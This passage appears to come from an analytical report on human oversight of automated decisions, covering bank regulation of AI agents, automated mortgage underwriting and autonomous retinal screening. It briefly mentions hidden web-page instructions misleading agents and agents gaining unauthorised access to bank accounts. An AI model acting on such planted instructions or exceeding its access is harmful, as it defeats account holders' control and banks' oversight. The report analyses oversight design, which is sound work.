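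Britain now offers the clearest chance to see whether companies choose to keep people involved in decisions. Its lenders and employers may automate decisions that similar companies in the EU may automate only under an exception. If British companies keep people involved in loan refusals and job rejections over the next few years, that would be good evidence that they value the oversight. The comparison would have to exclude companies that also serve EU customers, because they may use one procedure for both markets. It would also have to measure what the reviewers do, since many British employers believed that people were making the decisions when the software was.

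## How banks deploy generative AI and agents

American banks are a partial test of how much oversight companies choose when no specific rule requires it. In April 2026, federal regulators replaced their main guidance on the computer models that banks use and left generative AI and AI agents out of the new version. Banks could largely decide how to control these systems, although examiners could still ask what they had decided.

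### How a bank checks a model

Banks use models to make estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default. Model risk management is a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring these models. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces regulators' 2011 guidance on this process to the financial crisis. Before 2008, banks' models had underestimated how many investments could lose value together, and too few people had independently challenged the results.

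Suppose a bank has one model that predicts mortgage defaults and another that predicts how busy each branch will be. It would manage them in four steps:

1. It lists both models in an inventory and names a person responsible for each.
2. It sorts them by materiality, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the model and what the model is for. It also considers how complex the model is and how good its data are. The default model goes in the top tier.
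3. People with enough independence to be objective validate the default model, usually before the bank uses it. They check whether the method makes sense and compare its predictions with actual defaults.
4. The bank monitors the model in use, because one that worked in a boom may fail in a recession.

The branch model might need only an inventory entry and some monitoring. Banks therefore have long experience matching control to stakes, as the optimists expect. But none of these steps requires a person to approve each decision, so a validated model could score thousands of loan applications a day without anyone reviewing them.

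This process works poorly for agents. A validator can test a model that predicts loan defaults on past loans, but an agent chooses its own steps, and its risks change when its supplier updates the underlying model or the bank gives it a new tool. When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so checking each agent separately can miss errors that pass between them.

### The guidance that left out agents

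On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The table draws on the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and on summaries by the law firms Orrick (*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026) and Sullivan & Cromwell.

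| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No threshold at the OCC or Federal Reserve; $1 billion in assets at the FDIC | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | A broader range of quantitative methods | Only complex methods, excluding generative and agentic AI |
| Independence of validators | Detailed expectations about reporting lines, pay and authority | A rigorous review matters more than who reports to whom |
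| Consequence of not following it | In practice, often worked like a rule | No supervisory criticism |

The regulators said they had left out generative and agentic AI because these were "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to manage the risks. According to Orrick, they should use their broader risk management to choose suitable controls, and regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Examiners will probably keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its agents and who is accountable for each one, according to the American Banker piece.

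Banks also have financial reasons for caution. The same piece reports that insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard liability policies since January, that suppliers limit their liability to 12 months of fees in their contracts, and that courts are holding organisations liable for the AI systems they deploy. A bank may therefore have to pay for most of an expensive mistake by its agent, which makes more reviews worth their cost.

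The change is an imperfect test of whether banks are cautious by choice, because they still face these pressures and other laws. But it counts against SR 11-7 as an explanation for their caution. Model risk management works by testing and monitoring models, so SR 11-7 is probably not the main reason a bank has a person approve an agent's actions.

### What examiners have asked since April

The three regulators promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reported the promise in June, and in July the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The request had apparently not appeared by early December.

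Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by 12 June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. The first reported questions therefore came at most eight weeks after the new guidance, which gave banks very little time to dismantle controls, even if they wanted to.

In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners inspecting banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, sources told Reuters that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators were asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026,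 *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a disruption.

On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, adopted after an executive order, and the framework covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. The OCC (2026) comes close to the optimists' claim when it writes that control "could increase with the potential consequences" of an agent's failure, and that uses with serious consequences may warrant less autonomy and more direct human oversight.

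The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can intervene. Banks may choose between them based on how serious the consequences of an error would be, how easily they could reverse it, how autonomous the agent is and how many actions it takes. The law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that none of this creates requirements for banks.

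The OCC suggests that a bank may classify an agent's risk partly by the degree of human oversight, which could weaken the bank's controls. A bank could put an agent that makes payments in a lower risk tier because a clerk approves each payment, and then test the agent less thoroughly. If the clerk approves every payment without reading it, the bank would have reduced its testing because of a review that doesn't catch errors.

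The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators in October to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks formally, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that left agents out of their guidance.

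### Drafting and coding at named firms

In banks' best-documented uses of generative AI and agents, a person takes the final step. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, describes three of these uses. Hsu formerly led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

| Company | What the AI does | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
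| BNY, an American bank | Employees build agents on its Eliza platform, which supports more than 125 live uses of AI | Releasing an agent, which has its own approval process |
| DBS, a Singaporean bank | Agents draft credit assessments of companies for about 1,500 employees | Everything after the draft, as far as the description goes |
| Stripe, a payments company | Agents write more than 1,300 code changes that Stripe accepts each week | Reviewing each change before Stripe adds it to its software |

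JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run platforms comparable to BNY's. The limits on what any of these firms' agents may do are harder to establish, because outsiders have to rely on the firms' own descriptions. Hsu and colleagues report that many financial institutions struggle to say consistently which agents they use and what those agents are allowed to do.

At DBS and Stripe, the agent's output does little harm until someone acts on it. A bad credit assessment could contribute to a bad loan of many millions unless an employee corrects it. The stakes therefore depend on how carefully the employee reads the draft, which the number of people who receive drafts doesn't measure.

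BNY's approval process applies to an agent before release, not to each action afterwards. With 20,000 employees building agents, the bank could hardly have a specialist watch every agent. Hsu and colleagues recommend that agent-building platforms like BNY's enforce limits in software, so that no agent can exceed a set level of autonomy or reach data outside its job. They warn that a mistake in the platform, such as a template that grants too much access, would appear in every agent at once. Such a mistake would be an extreme case of the spreading errors in the cost model by Darapaneni and colleagues, so a bank has good reason to spend more on checking the platform than on checking individual agents.

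Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, advise taking banks' claims about AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", since there is no clear definition and no good way to measure the return. The choice of measure matters a lot at BNY, which has about 160 employees building agents for every live use of AI. Most of what those employees build may be experiments or small personal tools. If banks exaggerate how much they use agents, they may seem cautious partly because they have few agents doing anything risky.

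### Credit, payments and trading

In credit, payments and trading, an agent's action can directly cost the bank or its customers money. Hsu and colleagues sort agents into five tiers of autonomy and illustrate them with financial examples, but the examples don't show how common each arrangement is.

| Tier | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The agent suggests and a person does the work | Drafting a summary that an analyst publishes under their own name |
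| T1 | A person starts each action | Drafting one email to a client |
| T2 | The agent does a task in many steps, and a person approves every important action | Preparing a loan application and pausing before each change to the bank's records |
| T3 | The agent does the whole task and asks for help when unsure | Closing low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and passing on the rest |
| T4 | The agent acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | Approving or declining a card payment within milliseconds |

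The card example can fit the optimists' view, even though payments are a high-stakes business and no person is involved. A single card payment is usually small, a person could not review it in milliseconds, and the system can act only within preset rules, so the basic inequality would favour automation. It would favour review for a large wire transfer, which the bank cannot take back. Hsu and colleagues similarly rank actions by reversibility, with drafts fully reversible, holds on payments partly reversible and transfers of funds irreversible.

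The trading example is more worrying. If the agent wrongly closes an alert, an insider trader may go free at other investors' expense, and the bank may never find out. As with wrongly refused loans, the bank has little reason of its own to pay for careful review.

A system isn't necessarily safer because a person approves its actions. Hsu and colleagues consider an unsupervised agent that only reads data less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, unless the data are sensitive.

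### What surveys of financial firms show

Surveys suggest that few financial firms let AI make important decisions entirely alone. The figure the ICO cites, that 2% of AI uses are fully autonomous, comes from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The share of decisions that are fully automatic could be much larger, because a system that approves millions of card payments and a tool that helps with ten loans a year could each count as one use. The survey also came before most banks had agents.

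Before SR 26-2 appeared, two thirds of American banking leaders told KPMG that they had banned some autonomous decisions. If KPMG asked them again and got a similar figure, that would be evidence that the old guidance had not caused the bans.

In Germany, the Handelsblatt Research Institute surveyed 159 decision-makers in banking and insurance for SPS, a Swiss company that sells outsourcing services. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026), whose title says that financial institutions rely on human control of agents, reported the results:

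| Where firms use agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Advice to retail customers | 37.7% |
| Business with corporate clients | 32.1% |
| IT | 31.4% |
| Fraud prevention | 19.5% |
| Compliance | 16.4% |

Fewer firms use agents for fraud and compliance than for customer advice, possibly out of caution. But the figures don't separate agents that advise customers directly from those that help employees prepare for meetings, and the two uses need very different levels of control.

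The title's claim comes from the study's interviews, not its survey. The experts the institute interviewed wanted agents to prepare checks and handle standard procedures, and qualified employees to make the final judgement in complex cases with serious financial or legal consequences. This is almost exactly the optimists' claim, but it describes what a few people think should happen. One of them, Nils Abels, a board member at Hamburger Volksbank, a German cooperative bank, thought the greatest risk was trusting the technology too quickly, because after several good experiences employees start to assume that the results are always right. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues found tentative signs of the same problem.

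German firms must also comply with data protection law and, later, the delayed EU AI Act, so their caution isn't purely a choice. Among respondents, 32.1% named security and compliance requirements as an obstacle to introducing agents, and 36.5% named poor data, the most common obstacle.

### Pressure to cut costs

Banks want agents in large part to lower costs. In the German survey, 44% of respondents named greater efficiency as a main benefit, 31.4% productivity, 30.8% lower costs and 30.8% fewer errors. The OCC also promotes AI partly because it can lower costs and free skilled staff for more valuable work.

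A bank can save money with agents and still keep a person in charge of every decision, but the savings usually have to come from that person spending less time on each one. Suppose a credit analyst spends 20 hours writing an assessment of a company. An agent now drafts it, and the bank expects the analyst to finish five assessments in the same 20 hours. That leaves four hours for each, including checking the agent's figures against the company's accounts. If a proper check takes six hours, the analyst has to skip part of it, but the bank could still truthfully report in a survey that a person approves every assessment.

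Cutting staff because of the agent would make this worse, since the remaining analysts would have no spare time for a difficult case. The bank may not notice for years, because a loan that goes bad in 2029 looks much like a good one in 2026. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn about this combination of cheap work and slow checks.

Other evidence suggests that banks are moving cautiously despite these savings. Hsu and colleagues believe that adoption in finance is slower and more uneven than the technology would allow, because regulators, customers and business partners can't easily judge whether an agent is reliable. This fits the "speed limits" on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. If Hsu and colleagues are right, the shared method they propose for certifying agents could lead banks to give agents more work, as well as making that work safer.

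### Banks that shut out their customers' agents

Large banks have been much stricter with other companies' agents than with their own. JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked outside agents' access to their systems, as Daly (2026) reported in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*. The restrictions followed reports of agents gaining unauthorised access to customers' accounts. The banks said they struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent's actions.

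These restrictions don't show how the banks supervise their own agents. A bank knows what its own agent is allowed to do and can switch it off, but it may know nothing about an agent that logs in as a customer. The bank also loses little by blocking outside agents, and doing so may protect it from competitors that want to come between it and its customers.

The buyers here are the people and companies who use the agents. Some of them may have given an agent access to a bank account without controlling it enough, and the caution then came from the banks. If that happened often, it would count against the optimists, because few personal decisions have higher stakes. But Daly doesn't say how many incidents there were, and in some of them the agent may have accessed the account without its user's knowledge.

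### How to tell real approval from a formality

Banks often say that a person approves each important action their own agents take, but a written policy can't show whether that person pays attention. Hsu and colleagues propose an Agent Reliability Profile, a record of each agent's autonomy, where it works, the actions it may take and the controls around it. Each statement in the profile has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong.

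An agent belongs in T2 only if approval records show that people really review its work. The bank would look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether their screen shows which account or file the action would change. It would also plant harmless but clearly wrong proposals, count how many the reviewers catch, and block the rest before they take effect.

If a bank's payment agent prepares 400 transfers a day and a clerk approves each one in two seconds without ever changing anything, the agent is working alone in practice. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify it as T3, even though it is set to T2 in the bank's system. The bank would then have to show that the clerk can take over competently when the agent asks for help.

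The planted errors are the most important part of this test, because a clerk who knows that the bank measures time could wait ten seconds before clicking. But a small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and a bank that planted one error a week would need almost five months to plant 20.

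Hsu and colleagues also grade the strength of the evidence on three levels. At Level 1, the bank describes the agent from its own documents and settings. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor does. The agent's overall level is the lowest it achieves on any part of the profile. For example, if an outside firm has tested the agent's permissions but the bank has only described the approval process, the whole profile stays at Level 1.

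The proposal is still a draft, and no regulator requires it. Several of the paper's contributors work for MLCommons, the non-profit that would sponsor the profiles. But the proposal would give examiners a practical way to follow up when a bank says it has a human in the loop.

A bank that finds its approvals are a formality can restrict what the agent is able to do instead of adding reviewers. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with well-tested limits can be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable. The bank in the example could remove the clerk, cap the size of each transfer and block payments to new accounts. A survey would record this as less human oversight, although the customers' money might be better protected.

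## Automated mortgage underwriting and credit scoring as a precedent

American lenders have already handed mortgage underwriting, a high-stakes decision, largely to software. In the early 1990s, human underwriters read most applications and judged whether the borrower would repay. By 2002, about two thirds of home mortgages went through an automated system, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Lenders record which borrowers stop paying, so researchers can check how well people and software judged applications.

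### From an underwriter's judgement to a score

Underwriters used to work with "knock-out" rules. For example, a borrower's debt payments could normally take no more than 36% of income. In marginal cases, the underwriter had to judge whether, say, a large down payment made up for a low income. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) points out that defaults are rare, so few underwriters saw enough of them to learn which trade-offs were safe.

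Some developers first tried to copy human underwriters. In 1993 Countrywide, a large lender, introduced a system with rules based on watching experts make decisions. Such systems were fast and consistent, but they reproduced human decisions without testing whether those decisions were good, and statistical models of past loans worked better.

These models relied heavily on credit scores, which use a person's borrowing record to estimate how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's main competitor in buying mortgages from lenders, found that borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with scores above 660. The share of income going to debt payments was a much weaker predictor of default. Foote and colleagues explain that people tend to default after a shock such as losing a job, which can make even a small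 mortgage unaffordable.

An underwriting system combines the credit score with facts about the loan. Freddie Mac's one-page Gold Measure Worksheet, from the mid-1990s, did this on paper. It added or subtracted "risk units" for each feature of the loan, and a loan with 15 or fewer met Freddie Mac's standards. Foote and colleagues give three examples:

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
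| Loan as a share of the home's value | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| Credit score | Over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | Over 790: −16 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5%: +30 | Below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Months of savings in reserve | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | Fixed: 0 | Fixed: 0 | Adjustable: +6 |
| **Total** | **14: passes** | **17: fails** | **15: passes** |

Loan A passes even though debt payments take more than half of the borrower's income, which the old rule would normally have ruled out. Loan B fails because of the borrower's credit score, despite modest debts.

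Freddie Mac released its automated system, Loan Prospector, in 1995, and it gave most applications one of two results. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" meant that a human underwriter had to examine the application and could still approve it, so the software didn't refuse anyone by itself. Under this system of review by exception, an application went to a human mainly because of the borrower's risk of default, not the size of the loan.

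Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, can also approve a borrower whose loan Fannie Mae doesn't want to buy. Fannie Mae says the lender must then decide whether the reason for not buying the loan adds to the risk.

### Underwriters against the software

Freddie Mac compared a scoring worksheet with human underwriters on about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender under a programme for underserved borrowers. Scoring 700 of them with the worksheet took a few hours, while human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method rated about half of the loans acceptable, but the two ratings for a loan often differed.

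In the loans' first three years, the foreclosure rate was almost three times as high among those the worksheet rejected as among those it accepted. Loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they approved. Foote and colleagues quote a 2000 account of the test, which describes the human ratings as "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) tested two versions of Loan Prospector on the same loans. The table gives their results as Foote and colleagues report them. A delinquency rate of 1.00 means that borrowers fell 90 days behind at the average rate for all the loans.

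| Who judged the loans | Share accepted | Delinquency rate of accepted loans |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | About 0.2 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | More than 87% | 0.70 |

The 2000 version accepted far more loans than the underwriters had, and its loans still performed better than theirs. But Freddie Mac had used its confidence in the software to approve more borrowers rather than to minimize losses. If the 2000 version accepted every loan the 1995 version had, the extra loans had a delinquency rate of about 1.2, which is worse than the average.

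Freddie Mac had an interest in these results because it was promoting the software. The test also put the underwriters at a disadvantage, because the original lender had already approved every loan, which probably left out the applications that a person would most easily have rejected. But the test's great advantage was that Freddie Mac already owned all the loans, so it could see what happened to those the software would have rejected. A lender that follows its software never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

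A later experiment with car loans, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), avoids the selection problem because its 140,000 applications were randomly assigned to people or software. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. According to the published version, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. This counts against the common advice to automate easy cases and refer hard ones to people, because a referral helps only if the person judges those cases better than the software does.

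### Why lenders switched

Lenders were slow to adopt Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's automated underwriting systems. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system in the first half of 1997. An approval from Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector (LP) cost about $400 in late 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. One lender told a trade publication, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective". Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac accepted results from the other's system.

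Use of automated underwriting rose sharply in 1998, during a refinancing boom, and reached just over 60% by 2001. In earlier booms, lenders had needed to hire large numbers of underwriters. The shortage of underwriters made each human review more expensive, which made the software more attractive.

Automated underwriting eventually saved retail lenders about $1,300 per loan when they used it while taking the application, according to a Fannie Mae study reported in Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002). Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) found in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* that credit scoring raised profits at a large car finance company by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering larger loans to safer ones.

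Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that early users of Loan Prospector completed loans 3.6 days faster than similar lenders and refused applicants 11.3 days faster. Some lenders may have treated a "caution" rating as a reason to refuse, with little further review, though the study did not measure how carefully lenders reviewed those files. If they did, the human decision was close to a formality, a situation the EU's Court of Justice addressed in the SCHUFA case.

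This history gives a mixed result on the persistence test. Freddie Mac measured the software's accuracy before relying on it more, as the optimists would expect, but many lenders seem to have switched to it when they ran short of underwriters.

### What took the place of approving each loan

Lenders also had less to lose from a bad credit decision once they used the software. A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae normally has to guarantee that the loan meets Fannie Mae's standards, and may have to buy it back if it doesn't. Under Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2026), the lender does not have to guarantee the borrower's creditworthiness if Desktop Underwriter approves an eligible loan. This reduces the lender's loss, L in the basic inequality, so a second opinion from an underwriter is worth less.

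The waiver may discourage human review of the software's recommendations. A lender with grounds for a different decision can override the recommendation, but Fannie Mae then withdraws the waiver. If an underwriter has doubts about a loan the software approved but still wants to make it, the lender could end up with more liability than if nobody had reviewed the loan.

The lender remains responsible for the accuracy of the information in an application. Desktop Underwriter displays warnings when details are inconsistent, but Fannie Mae stresses that a lack of warnings does not mean the data are accurate. One warning appears when someone resubmits a loan unusually often, which Fannie Mae treats as a possible sign of data manipulation. For example, a broker might keep raising the stated income until the loan passes.

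Fannie Mae also requires monthly audits after loans close. If an audit finds errors beyond a set tolerance, the lender has to run the corrected figures through the software or, where appropriate, underwrite the loan by hand. A lender that does neither can lose the waiver, according to Fannie Mae.

Most of the control has therefore moved from the individual decision to the rules, the data and the audits. People still check whether an applicant earns $80,000 a year, but software decides whether that is enough. This is still oversight, and for judging credit risk it appears to work better than having people review each decision. But lenders did not design it alone. Lenders across the industry followed the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, both chartered by Congress, even for loans they did not plan to sell. The precedent is therefore weak evidence of what lenders would have done in a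 free market.

The new controls also protect lenders and investors more than applicants. American law entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, so they can dispute a mistake in their credit record, but they cannot easily challenge a model that is inaccurate for people like them. Rice and Swesnik (2014) report that even lawyers who defend major banks accept that credit scoring affects people of colour differently.

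Human underwriting was also unfair. In the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, told appraisers to put lower values on homes in minority neighbourhoods, according to a Duke University history of underwriting (2021).

### The part automation played in the 2008 crisis

The mortgage market collapsed about a decade after lenders began using these systems widely. Researchers have linked automated underwriting to the preceding housing boom, but mainly through the new lending rules it introduced, not through the loss of human approval.

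Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the two because Loan Prospector used new statistical rules from the start, while Desktop Underwriter at first mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing ones. Loan Prospector reportedly accepted some borrowers whose debt payments took up to 72% of their income. Among lenders that adopted it early, the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 22%. House prices also rose faster where these lenders had a larger share of the market. Early use of Desktop Underwriter had no clear effect on prices.

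Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that the spread of both systems, after Desktop Underwriter adopted similar rules, could account for a 16% rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005. They warn that this estimate relies on strong assumptions, including that later users had the same effect as early ones.

Foote and colleagues agree that technology loosened income limits in the 1990s, but they attribute the boom of the 2000s to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. Their main evidence is that average mortgages grew at a similar rate for rich and poor borrowers, whereas looser income limits should have helped poorer borrowers most. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the new rules increased borrowing at all income levels, so this pattern doesn't rule out an effect. The two explanations are compatible. In an earlier version of their paper, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018)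 suggested that the technology may have enlarged the boom by making it easier to act on optimistic beliefs.

Optimism also made lenders expect smaller losses. Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, told Duke University that lenders stopped worrying about whether borrowers could repay because they expected to recover their money by selling the house. A family could still lose its home, but the lender saw little risk to itself. This is a serious problem for the idea that high stakes produce caution, because lenders respond to the losses they expect, and they can all misjudge those losses at the same time.

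False information caused much of the remaining damage. Some brokers and lenders exaggerated borrowers' incomes, worked with dishonest appraisers to inflate home values, or added fake co-signers. The software processed this information as if it were true. In 2005 and 2006, average incomes in five states were up to 30% higher in mortgage records than in census data. In 2000, the gap was at most 10%. Foote and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect honest reporting, because borrowers had to document more of their income to qualify for larger loans.

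An underwriter might also have believed a forged payslip. But a former mortgage banker told Duke University that lenders began asking for fewer documents when they adopted automated underwriting, because they collected only what the software required. These weaker checks on the data probably did more harm than the loss of human judgement about credit risk, since the underwriters in Freddie Mac's test had shown little skill at judging that risk.

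After house prices fell, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made lenders buy back more loans that broke the rules. This liability made lenders follow the rules more carefully, but only after the losses had occurred. Lenders did not go back to judging every loan by hand. In 2023, more than 80% of loans to people buying a single-family home to live in went through Fannie Mae's, Freddie Mac's or the FHA's automated system, according to *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025). Regulators have also eased their oversight. When they replaced their guidance on banks' models in April 2026, they withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick.

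### When the pandemic made old data misleading

Some car lenders now automate all of their loan decisions, while others use people for some. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, used this difference to study how both approaches performed when COVID-19 suddenly changed borrowers' circumstances. Many lenders automate far more loans above certain credit scores, so Khoei compared borrowers just above those scores with borrowers just below. Automated and human decisions led to similar default rates before the pandemic, but the automated loans defaulted more often afterwards.

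Khoei's explanation is that the models were trained on data from a stable economy, while underwriters could see that people such as restaurant workers might soon lose their jobs. The underwriters approved smaller loans with shorter terms. Lenders also charged higher interest on the automated loans, which may have caused some of the extra defaults. At fully automated lenders, defaults rose most among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or small down payments. In the earlier randomised experiment, by contrast, software had done better than people on risky loans. Human judgement may therefore add little in normal times but a lot in a crisis.

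Lenders that still had underwriters sent more loans to them during the pandemic, but the shift was small. The underwriters had little spare time, and hiring more was slow and expensive. The basic inequality leaves out the time and expense of adding reviewers. A lender might reasonably decide in a calm year that human review isn't worth paying for, then be unable to get reviewers back when the error rate jumps.

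### Why agents are a harder case

Mortgage lending was unusually well suited to automation. Every application contains much the same facts, the software returns one of a few results, and after a few years it is fairly clear which loans have gone bad. Freddie Mac could run two versions of its software on the same old loans and see which was better. This kind of test doesn't suit a general agent, which chooses its own steps. For many of its tasks, nobody has a record of thousands of similar cases and their outcomes.

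Responsibility is also clearer in mortgages. Fannie Mae's contracts specify when it takes on the risk of a poor credit decision and when the lender must answer for false data. An AI agent's mistakes can be harder to trace to one company.

Some dangers of automated underwriting also apply to AI agents. Underwriting software approved loans based on false incomes, and hidden instructions on a web page can mislead an agent in a similar way. Shared systems can also spread a change quickly. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices moved more closely together in counties whose lenders used the same underwriting system. If thousands of companies build agents on one model, a faulty update could affect all of them at once.

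The closest parallel may be the rush of 1998, when lenders short of underwriters turned to software whose accuracy Freddie Mac had already begun to measure against real defaults. Companies that lack people to supervise their AI agents face similar pressure, but they usually don't have comparable evidence that the agents are reliable enough to work alone.

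## Health care: autonomous diagnosis and automated claims review

Like Freddie Mac with its underwriting software, medical regulators wanted evidence of accuracy before they let a few systems diagnose disease without a doctor. But insurers that buy software have quite different interests, because they pay for care and can save money when the software wrongly denies it.

### Software that assists and software that decides

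Most medical AI assists a clinician. For example, a program may mark a suspicious spot on an X-ray, but a radiologist still reads the image and decides what it shows. An autonomous system gives a result that no clinician has to check against the image. Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, add the condition that the system's creator assumes medical liability for its decisions.

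The difference between autonomous and assistive tools can be smaller in practice, because radiologists often follow a tool's wrong suggestions, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. An assistive tool's output can therefore effectively determine the diagnosis in many cases, even though a doctor signs every report.

### IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnosis in the United States

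In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the main cause of blindness among Americans of working age. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend.

Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas. If the photographs are clear enough, the software gives one of two results, according to the trade publication Retinal Physician. Either it has found "more than mild" retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should come back in 12 months. The software doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases. The FDA limited its use to people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

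In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff ran it after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded to establish the correct diagnoses. The main analysis covered the 819 people with complete results.

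The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of those patients that it caught) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. Its specificity (the share of other patients that it correctly cleared) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. It did best with patients whose retinopathy threatened their sight, for whom a miss would do the most harm, catching 37 of 38.

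The sensitivity result was close to the target. Forty patients had no complete grading from the reading centre, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, so a hospital that relied on laboratory figures would have expected far fewer missed cases. Abràmoff's company makes the system, so he had an interest in the outcome.

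Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 240 have more than mild retinopathy, about the same share as in the trial. The software would refer 209 of the 240 to a specialist, miss 31, and refer another 71 patients unnecessarily. If the clinic instead referred all 1,000 to a specialist who never missed a case, and only half went, the specialist would find about 120 of the 240. Requiring a human reader could therefore leave more disease undetected. The *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* cites research in which autonomous AI exams raised screening rates among young patients from 49% to 95%.

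### Who pays for the exam and for its mistakes

Abràmoff argues that a primary care doctor who uses IDx-DR is outsourcing the eye exam, so the system's creator should be liable for its errors. He told the American Medical Association that this is now the association's policy. His company accepts liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of the field, calls this arrangement exceptional.

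Under the contract, the manufacturer pays for the software's mistakes, so a clinic has little financial reason to have a specialist check the results. Fannie Mae's waiver has a similar effect on mortgage lenders. The manufacturer, however, has a reason to keep the software away from patients and photographs it can't judge well. Most of the control comes before the sale, from the trial and the FDA's limits, and no person reviews individual diagnoses afterwards.

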